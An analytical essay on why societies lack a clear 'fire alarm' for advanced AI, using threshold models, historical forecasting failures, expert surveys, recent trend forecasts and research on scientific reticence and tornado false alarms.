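Grace also asks what a fire alarm is supposed to make common knowledge. The most promising answer is that it is time to leave. Yet she would expect people to grumble on the way out that there is no fire, and if an alarm went off in her own house, she would feel silly standing outside and wouldn't expect much company. The other possible answers also have problems. The common knowledge can't be that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one. If it is only that the alarm is ringing, everyone still has to judge how seriously to take it, and can still look too frightened. It might be that there is a small chance of fire, say 1%, but hardly anyone knows what chance an alarm implies.

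She also argues more generally that if alarms sometimes fail to make leaving acceptable, nobody who hears one can be certain that everyone finds it acceptable this time, so it is hard for alarms to create common knowledge even when people do leave. This is a good objection to the strict version of Yudkowsky's account. It is a weaker objection to a looser version, in which people need only enough confidence in each other. Ann and Ben needed a little over 80% confidence, which an alarm that usually works could provide.

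Grace thinks that alarms get people out through a mixture of other mechanisms, one of which is impersonal evidence. If someone gets up because she smells smoke, her friends may doubt her sense of smell or her judgement, but if an alarm is beeping, she can point to that. This helps even if only one other person accepts the evidence, and it can help a little or a lot, so it doesn't depend on a moment when everybody becomes free to act.

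Authority probably matters more in schools and university halls, where most of the evacuations Grace has seen took place. Students leave because staying would mean an argument with the university police or the fire brigade. In the filmed experiment, the people who sat waiting responded very quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. The official who wrote the evacuation rule, perhaps years earlier, did not have to look frightened to get people to leave.

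People may also leave because it is the norm, or because they said beforehand that they would go if the alarm rang. The noise can also be unbearable, even to someone who is certain there is no fire. Each of these reasons lets people leave without revealing fear. Grace thinks a frail mother who insisted on going outside at the first whiff of smoke, or free beer in the car park, would work just as well.

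She guesses that alarms mostly help by alerting people who are asleep or in another part of the building. When she searched for stories of alarms saving lives, the ones she found were about people who had woken in the night or heard the alarm from elsewhere. None were about an alarm freeing a group from its embarrassment, though she admits that such a story would be less fun to tell. She also recalls fire statistics in which most of the dead had been awake, which puzzles her.

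If Grace is right, an AI breakthrough is unlikely to act as a fire alarm by itself, because people have to build alarms and learn what to do when they ring. She thinks the news that Stephen Hawking was worried about AI was more like an alarm than the AlphaGo program's victory over a champion at the board game Go was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgement. Even after an unmistakable event, people may not know how to respond. She considers Hiroshima a natural moment for the world to take nuclear weapons seriously together, but it is not clear what the equivalent of evacuating would have been. Surrender was one possibility, but Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

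### How worry builds by degrees

In Grace's account, worry builds in small steps, often starting with a joke. A joke lets a cautious person raise the subject without looking scared, but it is also easy to dismiss. If others respond seriously, the person can say a little more, but if they laugh and change the subject, the worry subsides.

Grace saw both directions in her own life. Her boyfriend once woke around three in the morning and asked whether she could smell smoke. She had already checked the house and found people on Twitter who could smell it too, so he went back to bed. The smoke came from a large fire far away. Another time, she and some colleagues were in the square of a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and moved on. Grace stayed worried and discreetly looked it up on her phone. She suspects that some of the others had been worried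 too, until people answered their jokes only with more jokes.

Once somebody leaves, those who remain learn that the danger is more likely to be real than they thought. Leaving also becomes less embarrassing, because someone has already done it and others are noticing the same thing. This is close to Granovetter's chain of thresholds, except that Grace expects the people outside to become a group of their own, which newcomers can join out of conformity rather than courage.

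Grace therefore recommends smaller groups. If a hundred groups of five heard an alarm separately, she expects some groups would leave, and others might follow if they saw them go. Granovetter's arithmetic supports this, since ten separate gatherings that each have a 10% chance of setting off a large response have a 65% chance of producing at least one. She also suggests that people discuss a worry in pairs before raising it with a large group, since it is easier to admit to one person.

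### Whether to expect a jump or a slope

Yudkowsky's account implies that open concern stays low until something makes it safe for everyone at once, and then jumps. Grace's account implies that it rises gradually, with setbacks. The threshold model can produce either pattern. In Granovetter's original crowd, one more person joins in each round, so participation rises steadily. If one person had a threshold of 0 and the other 99 had a threshold of 1, those 99 would all join in the second round.

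Gradually improving evidence can also cause a sudden jump in the number of people acting. Suppose that thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that each new finding slightly lowers everyone's threshold. Under Granovetter's rule, lowering the average threshold from 25 to 22 raises the final number acting from about one to about three. Lowering it again to 21 brings in everyone. People looking back would probably see the last finding as the alarm, even though it was no more impressive than the earlier ones.

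Even that jump looks gradual for most of its course. With an average threshold of 21, the number of people acting takes twelve rounds to reach about ten, but only four more to reach 100. An observer in the twelfth round would see the slow growth that Grace describes. A steady rise in concern therefore fits her account, but it could also precede a jump, or a stall, since growth in a slightly less willing crowd would have begun in much the same way.

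The small steps Grace describes make a group less likely to stall. In the threshold model a person either acts or does not, but someone who would never be the second to walk out may be willing to be the second to mention a smell. Each remark can help to fill a gap like the one that stopped Granovetter's riot. This supports her view that a group can usually manage without an alarm. The support is weaker if the small steps reduce concern, as they did after the bang, or if the necessary action has no small version. Unlike checking a house for smoke, which a few people can do, banning a technology takes a government, and it can't gauge the reaction to a ban with a casual remark.

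A public signal would make the most difference in a group where many people are privately concerned but a gap in the chain of thresholds keeps them from acting. If the chain is already complete, the group will act without a signal, though perhaps more slowly. If too few people are privately concerned, a signal will achieve little. Granovetter warned that thresholds are difficult to measure before people act, so it is hard to tell which situation a society is in.

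## Why signs of an approaching technology stay open to dispute

People could disagree about how near a coming technology was even if everyone said frankly what they thought. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that major inventions often seem decades away a few years before they arrive, even to the people who go on to make them. He relied mainly on stories about Wilbur Wright in 1901, Ernest Rutherford in 1933 and Enrico Fermi in 1939. Each story has a real basis, but the original sources are less clear-cut than the retellings.

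### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

In Yudkowsky's version, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years away. Wilbur told this story himself in a 1908 speech in Paris. But in a written account, which *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes, he recalled predicting that people would fly some day, though not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered the remark as "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The brothers' three accounts are all later recollections, and they agree that Wilbur was pessimistic but differ on how far away he thought flight was.

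Wilbur Wright was gloomy about the 1901 glider because it produced much less lift than the published tables implied. The brothers had set a distance record with it, and Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders himself, watched the tests and assured them that nobody had ever done better. Wilbur still considered the flights a failure because he was thinking about how much they still had to do.

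In a talk in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Rutherford warned that hopes of getting power from atomic transmutations were "the merest moonshine", according to *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). Yudkowsky describes this as a dismissal of energy from fission, but the talk came more than five years before fission was discovered. Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, which fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than it released. He also knew how much energy the atom held, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as afraid that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

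This defence is only partly convincing. A 1939 biography quotes Rutherford as saying that commercially useful control of atomic energy was not likely ever to be possible, a judgement that covers more than one method.

The physicist Leo Szilard tells the story about Fermi in *Reminiscences*. Szilard wanted to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret from Germany, and early in 1939 he asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to raise this with Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi pressed him, he said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release the neutrons a chain reaction needs, and he put the chance at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

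Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance in a conversation with Szilard, and Yudkowsky presents this as 90% confidence that one was impossible. The arithmetic is the same, but giving something a 10% chance does not rule it out. The only witness quoted is Szilard, who disagreed with Fermi. On 3 March 1939, weeks after the conversation, Szilard and Walter Zinn found the neutrons needed for a chain reaction in a single afternoon. The first controlled chain reaction followed on 2 December 1942, according to Anderson, a member of the team that produced it. Yudkowsky also says that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years away, but admits that he did not keep the citation.

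Szilard's own history supports Yudkowsky better than any of these stories. Szilard conceived of the chain reaction after newspaper reports of the "moonshine" speech set him thinking. He applied for a patent in 1934, assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and spent years looking for an element that would work. Probably nobody in the world took the chain reaction more seriously, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Sixteen days later, on 6 January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the decisive evidence that uranium splits, and before the end of the month Szilard had sent a telegram cancelling his withdrawal.

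### Who is in a position to know

A technology arrives when the best-informed team can build it, but most people who comment on it have only average knowledge. Their own inability to build it is weak evidence about whether the leading team can. When the first reactor ran at the University of Chicago in late 1942, nuclear power may well have looked as distant as ever to physicists outside the project, and most of the world learned of the work only from the headlines about Hiroshima.

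News of the aeroplane also spread slowly, even without wartime censorship. By October 1905 the Wrights had a machine that could circle and stay up for half an hour, yet American Heritage describes them as still unknown to press and public. *Scientific American* did not write that there could be "no further doubt" of their claims until May 1908, more than four years after the first flight. In those years, most people did not know that humans could already fly.

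A similar gap exists in AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies first use the systems that most speed up AI research internally, so much of the evidence is internal too. In autumn 2026 the independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that growth in computing power could not explain a recent acceleration in the company's progress. The public version omits the specific evidence for that conclusion, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR.

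Wilbur Wright was on the leading team when he wrongly predicted that flight was fifty years, or a lifetime, away, so his error needs another explanation. Yudkowsky's is that people estimate how long a task would take with the tools they have. Wilbur's estimate assumed working without a wind tunnel. Within months, Orville had made a small one out of what seems to have been an old starch box. One day of tests with it showed errors in the published lift figures, and the brothers then built a better tunnel.

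Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers are mistaken when they call AGI distant because their own work is so hard. Work at the frontier is always hard, since nobody pays top researchers to do what has become easy. He asked people on Twitter how old a result in neural networks must be before one graduate could match it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. In *November Inflection* (2026), an article on AI-assisted programming, a programmer recalls writing his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, without realising at the time that they would be his last.

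He also describes a panel of eminent AI researchers who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other suggested a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and a few months later it was about 70%.

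Yudkowsky infers that people who struggle to rule things out for two years can't know what will be impossible in ten. This doesn't always follow, since someone who can't forecast next Tuesday's weather can still be sure that January will be colder than July. But such a long-range forecast needs a reason behind it, such as the tilt of the Earth, and Yudkowsky complains that he seldom heard such a reason.

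### Whether the cases are typical

People retell these stories because the forecasters were wrong, so a collection of them will make experts look bad. A collection of successful forecasts would give a different impression. In 1921, twelve years before the "moonshine" speech, the physicist O. W. Richardson told the same scientific association that controlled atomic energy would provide "an illimitable supply of power", as the New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* (1921) reported. Such a collection could even make novelists look like reliable forecasters. In a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, a date Szilard considered exactly right, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956.

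Yudkowsky claims that people say a technology is decades away both when it is and when it is close, so these statements do not help tell the two situations apart. He is not claiming that experts are always too pessimistic, since he grants that people also said this about flight when it really was decades away. To test his claim, a researcher would have to list technologies without regard to how they turned out, including some that never arrived, and compare forecasts made thirty years ahead with forecasts made two years ahead. Stories about aeroplanes and nuclear energy cannot replace that comparison, because both technologies arrived.

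At least one forecast of AI progress has been checked against events. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made many predictions with specific dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in the first year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario, so they were grading their own work, and one year is a short test. Still, their error was far smaller than that of Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away and flew two years later.

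### The mathematics of waiting

A forecaster can also be surprised without having made a mistake. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die once a year, and a technology arrives when the die comes up 1. The chance is 1 in 20 each year, so the expected wait is 20 years. If the first ten rolls fail, the expected wait is still 20 years, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Even in the year before the technology arrives, a perfect forecaster will still expect it to take 20 years.

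If a technology has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the expected wait never gets shorter, so someone who plans to act when the expected wait drops to five years will never act. The chance that the technology arrives within the next five years also stays the same, at 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Real technologies may give more warning than a die. Suppose a technology needs five breakthroughs in a row, each with a 1 in 4 chance per year. The expected wait is again 20 years at the start, but it falls by four years with each breakthrough, so anyone who knows that five are needed can count down. Yudkowsky thinks that with AGI nobody knows how many are needed, so people are about as uncertain after each breakthrough as before. Much of the argument about timelines is about whether AI is more like the die or the countdown.

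Nor does a sign of progress necessarily settle much. Suppose that a person gives a 10% chance that AGI is near, meaning within five years, and then sees an impressive result. She thinks the chance of such a result by now was 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it is far. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that it is near is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.09 / 0.54 ≈ 17%.

The result was very likely if AGI is near, but also quite likely if AGI is far, so it adds only seven percentage points to her estimate that AGI is near. She would need four independent signs of this strength to get above 50%, but signs in one field are rarely independent, because faster chips or a single new training method can produce several of them.

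Not seeing the result would have been stronger evidence, lowering her probability from 10% to about 2%. Waiting for a sign is therefore reasonable when the sign almost always comes well before the technology. Yudkowsky doubts that AGI has any such sign, and he thinks there is a substantial probability that outsiders will see little until the end, as happened with the atomic bomb.

### Why milestones lose their force

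People also revise what a sign means after they have seen it. Before 1997, some people thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. One of them might have put the chance of a win at 90% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near and 10% if it was far off. A win would then have raised her estimate that AGI was near from 10% to 50%. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won, using methods that did not carry over to much else. On learning this, she might decide that the chance of a win with AGI far off had really been 80%, in which case her estimate would rise only from 10% to 11%.

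That revision was sensible. Yudkowsky himself argues that the first impressive tasks that computers master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a first success is always some evidence that the task was easier than it looked. He thought AlphaGo's success at Go was different because the program used more general methods, and that we could learn something about AI from it. But he could not show that it meant AGI was ten years away, and anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easy too.

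Mathematics has since followed the same pattern, but faster. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859.

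People can still discount these results. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on fast, checkable feedback, which is harder to get in a field like biology, and that AI could become superhuman in mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general. They also mention that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete. These are better arguments than "chess was easy", because they identify what the remaining tasks have in common. But someone who has now discounted chess, Go and the Riemann hypothesis should be able to name a result they would not discount.

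In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined the arguments sceptics would make shortly before AGI, including that no AI was writing computer science papers. An automated system has since generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, but few people seem to have changed their minds as a result.

### What expert surveys measure

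Expert surveys, like single results, can leave it unclear how near AGI is, because the answers can depend on how the question is framed. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues conducted a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2061, 45 years away. They asked others when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined answers didn't reach a 50% chance until 2138, 122 years away.

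Asking about occupations rather than tasks moved the forecast 77 years later, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yudkowsky concluded that the respondents had no real estimate to report and were saying what sounded respectable. The order of the questions may instead explain the gap. The people asked about all occupations first had to give dates for four particular jobs, and then for a job they expected to hold out especially long. Having given a late date for that job, they would have looked inconsistent if they had given an early date for all occupations.

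The same two questions appeared in later surveys, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the results:

| Survey | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a year in which language models improved a great deal, the 50% date for all tasks came forward by 13 years. But in 2023 the 50% dates for all tasks and all occupations were still 69 years apart. The experts' forecasts therefore depended more on which question they answered than on the year of the survey.

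Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked and which experts answer it. Researchers gave later dates when asked how likely the technology was to arrive by a given year than when asked in which year it would reach a given probability. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that those at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and with less uncertainty. Across the whole sample, the median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. Going from 90% to 99% was expected to take as long as reaching 90%, so a forecast depends heavily on whether "human-level" means most tasks or nearly all.

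### Forecasting from measured trends

Some forecasters now rely less on experts' impressions and more on measurements that nobody had in 2017. In 2023 the best AI systems could complete AI research tasks that take a person seconds, and by 2026 they could complete tasks that take hours or days. By Anthropic's own figures, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with at most broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If such trends hold, AI's advance looks more predictable than random, and people can see it coming.

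The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes regular forecasts of this kind. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

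In November METR published its findings on Anthropic. It estimated that the company's scores on a set of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. On that guess, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

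Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by moving their forecasts sharply. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Different ways of extending the trends put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. That range is much narrower than in the expert surveys, but several of the methods draw on the same company's data, and one uses employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up.

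The episode partly supports both sides. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November at less than 4%. Forecasters who had just become more confident were surprised within three months, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But they learned from measurements that they were wrong before the technology arrived, which most people who doubted the aeroplane never did.

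The harder problem is knowing which point on a trend matters. Forecasters have often used METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that an AI can complete. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what length would correspond to replacing human engineers, or whether any finite length would, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. Similarly, Chanute and Wilbur Wright disagreed about whether the Wrights were close to success, even though the brothers could measure their glides to the nearest foot.

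The November evidence has not produced agreement either. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's report. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained sceptical. Yudkowsky foresaw the disagreement, but he also thought respectable people would not say AGI was as close as ten years away until the signs were blatant. They now give much shorter timelines in public, so if AGI is still some way off, he overestimated the social barrier to making such predictions.

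He conceded that confident predictions might be possible a year or two ahead. The trend forecasters now make predictions at roughly that range, so he and they may disagree less than it seems. If so, the important question is whether a year or two is enough warning.

### Whether a sign comes early enough to use

A sign that comes two years before a technology is of little use if the response takes five. A society that waits for the sign will finish responding three years after the technology arrives, even if everyone believes the sign immediately. A year of argument about what it means would make that four years. The argument over the Wrights' machine continued for more than four years after its first flight.

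Chan and colleagues argue that legal, institutional and physical safeguards for AI can take years to establish, so they would come too late if governments began only once the capabilities existed. They recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. Preparation shortens the response, which weakens the argument that a late sign is useless. A government that has already written an emergency plan and worked out how to pause work in a data centre could do a lot with two years' notice.

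The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares AGI to an alien landing. If astronomers detected a spaceship that would arrive in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who sincerely thought preparations should start later would have a schedule showing how long before the landing each task had to begin. He takes the lack of such schedules for AGI as a sign that people are putting the work off.

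The comparison assumes that the ship is coming and that its arrival date is known. With AGI, both are in dispute, and acting too early can do harm. Chan and colleagues, who want urgent action, still tell policymakers to weigh the harm from delayed progress, which could include later medical cures, and the danger that a government will use its new powers to hold back every company except a favoured one. Early warnings that turn out wrong can also embarrass the people who gave them. Early work may also address the wrong thing. Other scientists' incorrect figure for the mass of helium led Szilard to focus first on beryllium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

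Even that work later proved useful. While studying beryllium, Szilard learned that radium makes it give off slow neutrons. In 1939 he borrowed $2,000 to rent radium and used this combination to test uranium. His wealthy friends had first wanted to know how sure he was that it would work.

A rough calculation shows when waiting makes sense. If a response takes five years and the technology has a 1 in 20 chance of arriving each year, a society that starts today has a 23% chance of being caught unprepared. If it starts next year, the chance is 26.5%. Waiting a year therefore adds expected harm equal to about 4% of the harm preparation would prevent. When that harm is a catastrophe, research, planning and renting a gram of radium are cheap enough to be easily worth starting now. Halting a whole industry might not be, for someone who thinks preparation would do little or that the technology's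 benefits are very large.

In this model, the calculation gives the same result every year until the technology arrives, so anyone with a good reason to wait this year will have the same reason next year. Yudkowsky noticed something similar in the early days of his institute, when donors who planned to give "next year" quite often had the same plan a year later.

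## What it costs to raise the alarm first

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If she warns people, she gains credit worth 20 points if she is right and loses 10 points in reputation if she is wrong. Her expected gain from speaking is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points and her expected loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she keeps quiet. But if the danger is real, her warning would be worth 1,000 points to society, so society's expected gain is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points, against the same expected loss of 9.

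The engineer will speak only if she thinks the danger is more than one-third likely, but society benefits from a warning once the chance is above about 1%. When the chance falls between those figures, a sensible person keeps quiet about a danger that everyone else would want to hear about, even if she isn't afraid of looking scared.

This calculation leaves out the harm a false alarm does to other people. If a mistaken warning would lead companies to abandon a useful product, and the total harm would exceed about 111 points, society would be better off if she stayed silent. Even brief warnings can be expensive. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings each year between 1996 and 2004. Her warning is also worth less than 1,000 points if somebody else would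 soon have found the danger.

### How each speaker helps the next

Suppose that people who give the same mistaken warning share the blame, so that each of n speakers loses 10/n points. If each still gains 20 points for being right, the nth person will speak once she thinks the probability of danger is above 1/(2n + 1). That threshold is 33% for the first speaker, 20% for the second, 14% for the third, 11% for the fourth and 9% for the fifth. The engineer, who puts the probability at 10%, is willing to speak fifth. Four people who have higher estimates or mind blame less have to speak before her, or five people like her have to sign a letter together.

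This is one reason people might have the different action thresholds in Granovetter's model. But the chain depends on how people share the credit. If five correct speakers also had to divide the 20 points, each would still need to be one-third sure, and the early speakers would not have made it easier for others to speak. Blame probably shrinks faster than credit, because it is hard to ridicule one person for a view that several respected colleagues hold.

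Grace guesses that the first person to act often makes the most difference. She points to footage of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a volunteer hears a group of actors give the same wrong answer to an easy question. When one actor gives the right answer instead, the volunteer gives it too, and is friendly towards that actor afterwards.

### Whether experts understate danger

Climate scientists have argued for years about whether consequences like these distort what experts tell the public. James Hansen, a climate modeller at NASA, encountered this problem during a lawsuit between car manufacturers and California's air regulator. He had asserted that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. In *Scientific reticence and sea level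 rise*, Hansen (2007) recalls that he could not do so on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with scientists in the field.

Hansen suspects there is a "John Mercer effect", named after the scientist who suggested in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative, although it was not obvious who was right. He also thought that cautious scientists were more successful at winning research money. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his work and criticized specific parts of the paper.

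Hansen admits he could not see how to prove that scientists were holding back. His best evidence is a 1989 magazine report on a conference held after he told Congress that human-made warming had begun. Participants told the reporter that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there. They were bothered by a scientist "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". A friend from Hansen's home town read the report and felt sorry for him, believing that the other scientists had shown he was wrong.

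In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that a simple wish to avoid mistakes would not explain the tendency, because scientists would then err in both directions. In the reviews they collected, forecasts of climate change had mostly been about right or too low. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. One exception is the IPCC's first report, which predicted more warming than occurred.

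Their most detailed climate case is the IPCC's 2007 report. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models implied, but the IPCC assumed that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant and published a range of 18 to 59 cm of sea-level rise by 2100. Individual scientists soon produced estimates as high as two metres. Several IPCC authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had. That is a respectable reason for leaving out a number for faster ice flow, but anyone who saw only the published range could easily think that the omitted rise was small.

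NASA scientists had already been attacked for a dramatic forecast. In February 1992 they warned that a major ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because they had measured very high levels of an ozone-destroying chlorine compound. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected, and the hole did not form. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of trying to create a panic for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". The chemistry was sound, and an Arctic ozone hole did form after the unusually cold winter of 2010–11. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable episode in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

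They think outside pressure is only part of the explanation. Many geologists resisted the theory that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational, though no industry stood to lose from it. Scientists value restraint, and on politically charged subjects their critics also push them toward it.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls the evidence that scientists are reticent "weak tea". He thinks the cases show only that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can merely describe. He also points to scientists who readily made dramatic predictions. Some extended a curve to predict the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and others predicted in 2008 that the globe was about to cool. He finds the idea of reticence suspiciously convenient, because anyone with an exciting doomsday theory can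 use it to dismiss experts who disagree, and no reticent scientist will admit to it. A scientist who signed himself Stefan replied under the post that dramatic forecasters are exceptions, and that people who speak out face ridicule from colleagues, public attacks and a loss of credibility.

A later comparison of projected and actual sea-level rise partly supports both Schmidt and Hansen. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC projected in 1996 that the sea would rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9 cm. But the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have come close partly because it overestimated something else. The total supports Schmidt's view that scientists generally report what they find, but the ice sheets were the part of the forecast that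 worried Hansen.

Scientists may give a low forecast because they prefer calculation or because they fear ridicule. To distinguish these motives, researchers would have to ask scientists in confidence what they expected and compare the answers with what they published. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, came close to making this comparison in an interview with Brysse. He said that for many climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in the IPCC's report. He thought they feared that people would stop believing them if they cried wolf too often.

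### Whether people stop listening after false alarms

*Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) notes that some people defend reticence because it protects scientists' credibility. If those people are right, someone who raises a false alarm also harms the credibility of whoever gives the next warning.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the effect of false alarms in laboratory experiments, described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. But the volunteers could do nothing to avoid the shock, so the experiments did not test whether people who are less afraid also take fewer precautions.

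Tornado warnings allow a more practical test because there are many of them and about 75% are false. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Longer notice saved lives, but the two effects were about the same size, so forecasters could not reduce casualties simply by trading longer notice for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. By 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms,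 giving shorter notice*, forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed storms.

Survey results are less consistent. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had detected no cry-wolf effect. They interviewed people within a month of a warning about what they had done. The share of false warnings in a person's county predicted whether they had protected themselves, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between the actual share of false warnings and protective action in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take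 shelter.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Deaths depend on the strength of buildings and the time of day as well as on whether people heed a warning. Simmons and Sutter tried to control for other influences, but places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous in ways they didn't measure. The surveys relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, which may be too flattering.

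Residents and forecasters also mean different things by a false alarm. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the Weather Service records a false alarm, while someone who watched it pass may feel well warned. Trainor and colleagues found that people's definitions varied widely, and the Weather Service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false. This would explain why people's impressions do not match the official figures. It also makes the casualty results more puzzling, since people are unlikely to lose trust over mistakes they haven't noticed. Perhaps they sense that local warnings are unreliable but can't estimate how often they are wrong. The odd result in Lim and colleagues could be because people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often.

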